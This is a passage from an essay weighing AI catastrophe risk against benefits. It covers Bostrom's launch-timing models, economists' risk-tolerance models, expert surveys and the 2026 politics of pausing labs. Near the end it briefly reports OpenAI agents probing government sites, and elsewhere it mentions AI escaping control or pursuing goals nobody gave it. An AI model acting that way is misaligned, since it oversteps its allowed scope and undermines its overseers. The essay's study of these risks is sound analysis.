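He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone, *L*₀ the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, and *L*₁ the life expectancy if the launch succeeds. Launching raises life expectancy when

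(1 − *x*)*L*₁ > *L*₀, or *x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years and *L*₁ at 1,400, so the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

He gets the 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, which is about 73. This is slightly too low, because someone who has already reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but even 50 years would give a break-even risk of 96%. The result depends much more on the 1,400. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year, and someone who kept that risk for life would live about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

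The 97% figure describes an average, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept such a risk. Bostrom himself points out that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it.

### How long to wait

Few people who want to delay superintelligence want to give it up for ever, so Bostrom's next model lets safety research lower the risk while the world waits. His condition for waiting a little longer can be written as

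*rP* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

*P* is the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. The left side is the risk that another year of research removes. The right side is roughly the share of people who would die during that year but would have been saved by a launch.

The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the rows above it.

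| What the model counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 9.4 years | 19% |
| A 3% annual discount on the future | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life twice as good after the launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Each extra year of life worth less than the last | 8.5 years | 20% |

Discounting favours waiting here, because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life more than the value of the next few decades. A better life after the launch favours launching sooner, but even if that life were infinitely good, the best wait would still be 3.6 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

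Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor very slow. If research removed 90% of the risk each year, waiting 1.7 years would be enough. If it removed only 1% a year, then under the first row's model, launching immediately would be best, even with a 50% risk of killing everyone, because waiting would reduce the risk so slowly.

These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom sets the death rate, *m*₀, at 2.5% a year (1/40). That would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. He chose the rate to give people an average of 40 more years of life, but a constant rate puts too many of the deaths in the near future. At the real rate of 0.75%, the best wait in the first row rises from 9.4 years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so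 the best wait is somewhere between these two figures.

### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom's fuller models separate the time before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, but then they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He assumes that safety research after that point goes very fast for weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year, and then slows as the easier problems run out.

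Suppose the risk from launching AGI is 20% when the system first exists, and six months of work on it halves that risk. The pause lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, while about 0.4% of the population dies during those months. If further research removes only 2% of the remaining risk each year, waiting another year lowers the risk by 0.2 points while about 0.7% of the population dies, so launching is better than waiting. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

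On the same assumption that a month of research is worth more once AGI exists, it can make sense to reach AGI sooner and spend some of the time saved on the pause. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would normally take five years, but the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years.

In another model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and learn from repeated tests. Their best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than set a launch date in advance. Bostrom adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

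That is a serious weakness in the plan, because it puts the pause at the moment when a working AGI is ready to deploy and the pressure from rivals is greatest. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one where the leading developer uses up its lead, but he estimates current leads at a few months. In Tan's model, a lab that was certain its rival would deploy wouldn't pause at all. If developers move quickly to AGI as the plan advises, and competition then prevents the pause, they will have given up years of safety research for nothing.

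The burst of safety progress is also an assumption. It is plausible, for the same reasons Anthropic gives for studying frontier models, but nobody has measured how quickly the risk from a real AGI would fall. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, such as driving the work to less scrupulous developers, but he offers no similar list for hurrying.

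### Who counts and who decides

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause". If anyone objects to the reckless conclusion, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom states the restriction openly, including in his subtitle, but people can easily repeat the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan without mentioning it.

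The restriction greatly affects the result. If extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, because it also prevents all future generations, the bar for a year's delay falls from 0.75 points to 0.075. Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work. Answering critics online, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but his waiting times are therefore not advice for anyone who cares about future generations.

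Many living people care about future generations, so leaving those generations out also leaves out something that existing people want. Bostrom's paper considers how much people care about one another. Grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the young may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. Those concerns don't include the wish that humanity should continue after everyone now alive has died. Online, he pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations. That is true, but someone can save little for future generations and still be horrified by the idea that there won't be any.

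Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a handful of companies or governments could launch superintelligence on everyone's behalf. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's people. He doubts they would get it, because he expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess about public opinion, but his objection holds even if he is wrong, because a risk can be worth taking without anyone having the right to impose it on others.

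Another objection is that not everyone would share in the gains. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore shortens the best wait. But this assumes they would get the treatment, and his paper leaves out most questions about who would benefit. Suppose only 1% of people got to live for 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40. Average life expectancy would be 53.6 years, and the break-even risk would still be 25%, even though the other 99% would face that risk of death and gain nothing.

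Superintelligence may also not be the only way to extend life. Bostrom accepts that people would lose much less by waiting if there were a treatment for ageing. If they knew that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. But he treats this as a separate scenario and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Even a modest chance of such a treatment within a few decades would strengthen the case for waiting, especially for the young, who are most likely to live to see it.

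### How much risk economists would accept

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year it runs. Whether the growth is worth the risk depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, while if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

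Jones starts from US estimates that value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. In his model, society should run the AI until the ratio reaches 10, which is the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% annual risk of extinction. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, it takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, it takes only 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never turn the AI on, because the stopping point falls to 5 and the ratio is already 6.

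In his second model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth is not worth much risk, because well-being has an upper limit and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. A lower death rate, however, can directly offset a risk of extinction, because both change people's chances of staying alive. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that the case for taking a large risk depends much more on living longer than on getting richer. Their figures differ partly because Jones assumes AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, while Bostrom multiplies the years people have left by 35.

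Jones also notes that both of them depend on his model treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the levels in the table.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious. In their main case, γ is 1.5, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and society discounts the future at 3%. The highest risk of immediate extinction worth taking is then 0.28%, but it rises to 45% if γ is 1.

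Much of their caution comes from how they value life. Their figures imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If their main case used Jones's value, the tolerable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 16%. They also leave out longer lives, which Jones found make the biggest difference. Their 0.28% is therefore a weak answer to Bostrom, whose argument is mostly about living longer.

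Growiec and Prettner's case for spending more on safety holds up better. Even if γ is 1, they find that society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing at 30% a year would make up the difference in about seven years. They contrast this with actual spending on AI safety, which is close to zero as a share of the world economy.

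### What waiting would really give up

Both papers compare using a dangerous AI with never using it. Waiting two years would postpone the benefits, which is a much smaller loss than giving them up. Jones himself notes at the end of his paper that it may be best to delay until the risk can't be lowered any further.

Houlden (2024) added a delay to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In one exercise, AI raises growth to 30%, and a six-month pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3%. In most cases, the pause lowers that value slightly, by around 0.4% at worst. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, but a pause isn't worthwhile if it improves safety only a little.

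Delaying AGI by a year would lead to about as many deaths whether it would otherwise arrive in 2028 or 2048. The date matters because holding AGI back delays it only if someone could otherwise have built it. If nobody could build AGI before 2048, holding it back in 2028 would cause no deaths, because AGI could not have saved the people who died that year. If it could arrive in 2028, the decision would affect people who are already old or ill.

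Even then, the full 0.75 points applies only if AGI would prevent every death and each year of delay would hold back the cures by a full year. A more realistic bar is

0.75 points × share of deaths prevented × years the cures slip per year of delay × chance that AGI goes well

If AGI would prevent half of all deaths, each year of delay would hold back the cures by six months, and the chance of success is 80%, then a year of delay must raise that chance by at least 0.15 percentage points to be worthwhile.

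Slow clinical trials don't by themselves make a delay easier to justify. If cures reach patients ten years after AGI, delaying AGI by a year still delays the cures by a year. But the delay does less harm if something other than AGI is holding the cures back. During a pause, for example, hospitals could expand their trial capacity and existing AI could continue to look for drugs. If trials would have been the bottleneck, the cures might arrive only a few months later, or no later.

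Bostrom also acknowledges that a treatment for ageing could come from specialised uses of AGI that don't require full deployment. If so, developers could keep a new system under tight control and use it for medical research while they continue to test its safety. Patients would then lose much less from a pause before full deployment than in his main models.

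## Why the same belief raises estimates of both catastrophe and benefit

Anyone who becomes convinced that AGI is near has reason to raise their estimates of both catastrophe and benefit. Amodei, for example, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, and also that it could end in disaster for civilisation. Some people find this combination so odd that they suspect one half of it is insincere.

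### Multiplying two probabilities

As with Amodei's promise of cures, the chance that AGI arrives by some date and leads to a particular outcome is

P(AGI by that date) × P(outcome, given AGI)

The second term is a conditional probability, the chance of the outcome if AGI arrives. Suppose an outsider gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 and an insider gives it 80%. They agree that, if it arrives, it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 50% chance of bringing vast benefits.

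| | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2030, then catastrophe | AGI by 2030, then vast benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Insider | 80% | 8% | 40% |

Both of the insider's estimates are sixteen times the outsider's, but both people think the benefit is five times as likely as the catastrophe. If *B* is the value of the benefit and *C* is the harm from the catastrophe, the expected value of AGI by 2030 is P(AGI) × (0.5*B* − 0.1*C*). Raising P(AGI) changes the size of this value but not its sign. The two people should therefore agree on whether building AGI is a good idea, although the insider expects to have less time to decide. The answer depends on whether the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as the benefit would be good.

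### Estimates without a deadline

People in the field call their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe their "p(doom)", and they often give it without an end date. If the outsider and the insider are both sure that AGI will arrive eventually, they should both put this risk at 10%, whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2070.

The expected date of AGI affects an open-ended estimate only if the chances of catastrophe or benefit depend on when AGI arrives. They might, because a near date leaves less time for safety research, as in Tan's model. Suppose AGI before 2030 would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and a 45% chance of vast benefit, while later AGI would carry a 5% risk and a 55% chance. The insider's overall estimates are then 17% for catastrophe and 47% for benefit, and the outsider's are about 6% and 55%. In this example, believing that AGI is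 near raises the estimate of catastrophe and lowers the estimate of benefit, which counts against going ahead.

An early arrival could also be a reason for optimism. Someone who thinks today's leading labs are unusually careful might expect AGI to go better in 2028 than in 2050, when others could be ahead. Either way, the conclusion depends on a further belief about how the date affects safety.

### One description, two essays

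Estimates of both catastrophe and benefit rise largely because people expect AGI to be powerful and fast. In *Machines of Loving Grace* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei drew very different conclusions from the same description of powerful AI. In the later essay, he asks what a national security adviser should do if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in about 2027. He adds that their motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien.

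| What powerful AI can do | In *Machines of Loving Grace* | In *The Adolescence of Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Outdo the best biologists | Major discoveries come ten times faster | Small groups could make biological weapons |
| Work alone for days or weeks | AI runs research projects itself | AI could pursue goals nobody gave it |
| Run as millions of copies | Many projects advance at once | A government could watch and control its whole population |
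| Do the work of skilled staff | Economies grow much faster | Half of entry-level office jobs could go within five years |

Almost nothing in the table depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrived in 2060, it could still design both vaccines and viruses, although governments would have had longer to prepare.

The essays don't contradict each other, because the first assumes that people have already dealt with the risks. Amodei describes it as the dream of a civilisation that "had made it through to adulthood". The chance of vast benefit therefore has two parts:

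P(benefit, given AGI) = P(risks handled, given AGI) × P(benefit, given AGI and risks handled)

If the first part is 80% likely and the second 60%, the chance of vast benefit is 48%. *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the second part and *The Adolescence of Technology* is about the first. Neither essay estimates how likely the risks are to be handled, and Amodei writes in the later one that nothing in it is meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood". A reader who accepts both essays in full still doesn't know whether the odds are good enough to proceed.

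Rendall and colleagues find the same potential for both benefit and catastrophe in international relations. Abundance from AGI could remove a major cause of conflict, and AGI could help countries monitor arms control agreements. But AGI could also make countries unsure who is stronger, a common cause of war, or escape human control.

Both estimates depend heavily on how powerful AGI is assumed to be. If the insider still gives AGI an 80% chance by 2030 but now expects a system that works at human speed and spreads slowly, the conditional probabilities might fall to 1% for catastrophe and 5% for vast benefit. The insider's estimates would then be 0.8% and 4%, a tenth of what they were.

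### What AI researchers told surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the best-known evidence on what researchers expect. Its October 2023 survey drew responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. Respondents were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

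Among respondents, 64% gave some probability to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

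The question told respondents to assume that such machines would exist, so their answers show only how likely they thought an outcome was if the machines were built. This can help show whether expecting AGI sooner makes people think it more dangerous. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave such machines a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median didn't change. If these researchers thought an earlier date made AI more dangerous, it had little effect on their answers. However, the two surveys had different respondents, and 2047 may still have seemed comfortably far away.

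The figures are unreliable in other ways. One group gave a median probability of 5% to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Another gave 10% to the same result happening because people couldn't control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The respondents also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but AI proved the Riemann hypothesis three years after the survey. Their dates deserve little weight now, but their mix of hope and fear may be less outdated.

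*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports less alarm among 4,260 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. Of these, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in another survey. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use, misuse, misinformation or jobs. This is compatible with the earlier survey, since a person who sees a 5% chance of extinction can still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

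Tech Brew (2025) reported that respondents in that survey who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. This is some evidence that people who believe AGI is coming tend to be optimistic about it on balance. But people who think AGI is inevitable may not think it is near, since they could expect it in 2080.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

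A newer set of forecasts is more relevant to the question because the same panel considered both slow and fast AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

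The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the dangers, with forecasts from May and June. A catastrophe here means AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the benefits, with forecasts from June and July.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
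|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 | 95 |

Rapid progress raises both the risk of catastrophe and the benefits. If an insider gives the rapid scenario an 80% chance, an outsider gives it 5%, and both assign the remaining probability to the slow scenario, their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 are 8.4% and 2.4%. The insider considers rapid progress 16 times as likely as the outsider does, but catastrophe only 3.5 times as likely, because a slow start still leaves 70 years in which AI could become dangerous.

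The figures also suggest that an earlier arrival makes AGI more dangerous. In an earlier round, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. AGI should therefore still arrive this century in many of the futures where progress is slow. Even if it arrived in only half of them, and caused every catastrophe in the slow futures, the risk given AGI would be 4%, well below the 10% for rapid progress. The forecasters' main reason for the higher risk was that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the rapid scenario may also describe a more powerful AI than some of them expect later, so we can't attribute the whole difference to timing.

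This evidence suggests that the panel believes in a link between speed and danger that didn't appear in the 2023 survey. The panel's answers measure that belief better because its members were asked about speed directly.

The experts expect much less from powerful AI than the labs' leaders do. In the rapid scenario, the three diseases still kill half a million people in 2050, long after the end of Amodei's compressed century. The median forecast for growth in rich countries in 2050 is 5% a year, and the panel expects people's satisfaction with their lives to hardly change. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei about when powerful AI will arrive and what it will be like, and still expect a far smaller benefit.

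The experts' dates are also much later than the insiders'. If AGI arrives this century, their median year is 2050 and their 25% mark is 2039. The survey closed in May 2026, before the autumn's advances in mathematics.

### The numbers that leaders give

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects public p(doom) estimates. The list dates from August 2025 but doesn't include the date of each estimate.

| Person | Position | Stated p(doom) |
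|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | 10–30% |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher, now on OpenAI's board | 46% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Computer scientist, formerly at Google | 10–20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | Academic computer scientist | 20% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Critic of all superintelligence projects | Over 95% |
| Yann LeCun | Computer scientist, long at Meta | Under 0.01% |

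The list has no figure for Altman or Hassabis. These people also don't all mean the same thing by "doom", which can cover extinction, permanent loss of control or some other catastrophe. The definition can greatly change the estimate. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) reports that 272 experts saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk, but a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

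In a Forecasting Research Institute study of 22 forecasters and specialists, the worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A gap this wide can't come mainly from different timelines. If the groups had agreed about what powerful AI would do, and the worried group had been certain it would arrive this century, the sceptics would have had to give it a 0.6% chance of arriving. Hardly anyone in the field is that doubtful, so the sceptics must have differed mainly in thinking that powerful AI would be much safer.

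Data on ordinary lab staff are much scarcer. No public survey seems to have collected timelines, p(doom) and expected benefits from a representative sample of people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such a survey could show whether staff with shorter timelines give higher estimates of both catastrophe and benefit. Until one exists, claims about what insiders believe rest on statements from executives, former employees and staff who choose to speak.

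Surveys that compare industry with universities are weak evidence about frontier labs, because most people in industry don't work at one. In the 2023 survey, both groups gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and industry gave a slightly higher one to an extremely good outcome (12.75% against 10%). Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) also found no systematic difference between industry professionals and its other experts. The groups differ more in how much they trust companies. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

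### Other reasons to expect extremes

The arithmetic explains why people with short timelines give high estimates, but not why so many people at the labs have short timelines. One reason is that they chose to work there. Selection can greatly change a group's average, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave an average extinction risk of about 50% before it began. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16%, with a median of 5%.

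What people believe about AGI probably affects whether they join a lab. People who think AGI is a fantasy have less reason to join, and people who are almost certain it would kill everyone mostly refuse to build it. That would leave staff who see a large benefit and a serious but bearable risk, as Amodei and Musk say they do. This selection makes their agreement with one another weaker evidence than it looks, though they may still be right, since those who understand a technology best may also be the most eager to work on it.

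Some people at AI labs may also like to think that their work is important. High estimates of risk and benefit both make building AI seem more important than, for example, building office software. If this were the main cause of their high estimates, those estimates should become less extreme after they leave. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and still has some of the shortest timelines in the field, but he now forecasts AI for a living, so his work still depends on AI being important.

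Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, calls Amodei's essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy. Anthropic's safety work also makes its models more reliable, which businesses value, and the essay repeatedly mentions the "constitution" that sets Claude apart from its rivals. Kahn thinks Amodei's warnings serve Anthropic's commercial interests, but doesn't think he is insincere.

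Commercial interest explains the promises better than the warnings. Any AI company gains if investors expect its products to transform the world, but warning that they might kill people also invites regulation and protest. The warnings help a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals, so commercial interest is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic than for the field. Hinton and Bengio have no frontier lab to promote, yet their figures fall within Amodei's range. LeCun worked for a company with just as much to gain from excitement about AI, and his figure is the lowest on the list.

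### How people usually judge risk and benefit

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found that the more useful people think an activity is, the less risky they tend to think it is. The usual explanation is the "affect heuristic", in which people judge both risk and benefit by their general feeling about the activity.

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, including Slovic, tested this with 602 young Swedish adults in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (2020). Participants rated 64 activities, including surgery, skydiving and buying shares, from 1 to 7 for risk, benefit or both. Across the activities, average risk and average benefit had a correlation of −0.85, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation was −0.86 when one group rated only risk and another only benefit, so people weren't just adjusting one answer to balance the other. Earlier experiments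 also showed that favourable information about an activity made people think it both more beneficial and less risky.

Skagerlund and colleagues point out that risk and benefit are often unrelated or rise together, and they give nuclear power as an example of something both risky and useful. Powerful AI would be another example if Amodei's description is right. Someone who judges AI mainly by whether they like it will raise one estimate and lower the other, while someone who thinks mainly about how powerful it is will move both in the same direction.

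Insiders who give high figures for both therefore seem to break Slovic's pattern, but so do many AI scientists outside the labs. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. The pattern is also much weaker when researchers look at individual people instead of averages. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* found correlations between perceived risk and benefit of only −0.15 and −0.20 for illegal file sharing, and cites an average of −0.12 from earlier work on a range of behaviours. With a link that weak, many people will see both high risk and high benefit in any given activity or technology. Holding both views is some evidence that a person isn't relying on a general feeling about AI, but it doesn't show that either estimate is accurate.

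Experts as a group still lean towards the benefits. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments in AI. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and they gave risk less weight in their overall judgement. According to PsyPost, the German public's views of how likely a development was had little or no connection with their views of its risks or benefits. They seem to have judged likelihood separately from risk and benefit, as the calculation requires.

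### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the description of AI that makes both estimates so high. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products from them and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last two steps are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which gives society time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

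On this view, reaching AGI would not suddenly transform the world, so neither a catastrophe nor a century's progress in a decade is likely, even if AGI is near. The insider who expected AGI to spread slowly also considered both less likely. AGI would still bring many familiar problems, such as fraud, accidents and inequality, and large benefits that arrive gradually.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that most AI researchers already see AI this way, because so few of them named existential risk as their main worry. But the question asked for only a single worry, so the answers can't establish that. The slow spread of AI through American businesses is better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

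The argument that AI is a normal technology and will spread slowly is stronger for benefits than for catastrophes. A new drug has to pass through trials, factories and clinics, and cautious firms have to trust an AI accountant before they use it. But a computer virus can spread without its victims choosing to adopt it, and a lab can put a new model to work on AI research the day it finishes training. If AI is a normal technology in hospitals and offices but not inside the labs, some of the dangers could arrive faster than the benefits.

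## How a near date is used to argue for slowing down

Someone who expects AGI within two years, and thinks safety research needs longer than that, has a reason to want more time. Under Tan's formula for how safety grows with research, with λ at 0.2 a year, one more year of research raises the chance of a safe system by 12 percentage points if AGI is two years away, but by only a third of a point if it is 20 years away. If an unsafe system would kill everyone, a year's delay has to cut that risk by about 0.75 percentage points to save lives on balance, so it would do so if AGI is two years away but not if it is 20 years away.

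The argument also requires that researchers can use the extra time well and that there is a way to get it without giving the lead to someone less careful.

### The pause letter and the call for a ban

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. It proposed that labs and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. Musk signed the letter the same month he started xAI.

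Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In Time magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and he and Soares made the case at length in their 2025 book. Their argument depends less on dates than the letter's did. A near date makes the ban urgent, but they think that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will kill everyone, even if that happens in 2050.

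No leading lab paused. The usual reply was that rivals would continue, so a lab that stopped would give up its influence for nothing. That is a fair objection to asking one company to stop alone, but the letter had asked all of them to stop together. A better objection was that nobody could have checked whether the labs had stopped, especially in China.

### How the labs' position moved in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei still called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if the democracies agreed to slow down, authoritarian states would keep going. He did allow for a slight slowdown, in which democracies could deny those states advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

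In February Anthropic put the same reasoning into its safety policy. The old policy committed the company to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise from the new one, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic can still pause, but without the promise other labs have less reason to be confident that it will. In the extension of Tan's model in which a rival might hold back, the pressure on a lab to deploy falls as it becomes more confident that the other will wait.

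By June Anthropic was asking for a collective version of what it had given up. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted the company as wanting the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw reason to think some models could be capable of recursive self-improvement within two years. The company used agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause, which it said would hold only if all the leading labs joined and could show they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think the call was genuine and expected Amodei to keep going at full speed.

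On 28 July employees of the rival labs issued a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,171 signatories. It says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. It adds that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone down. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

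The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Some wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

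Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He calls this "pacing", meaning that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm it, while training continues. His plan has three steps: companies admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Some versions of the second would need government help for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

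*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman replied the same day, agreeing and saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its agents had behaved unexpectedly online. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The earlier one, in August, lasted two weeks and covered only some reinforcement learning. These pauses were short and came in response to trouble, so they provide little evidence about whether a lab could stop for a year. But OpenAI did stop on its own twice, and it is still one of the leading labs.

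### Why not in 2023?

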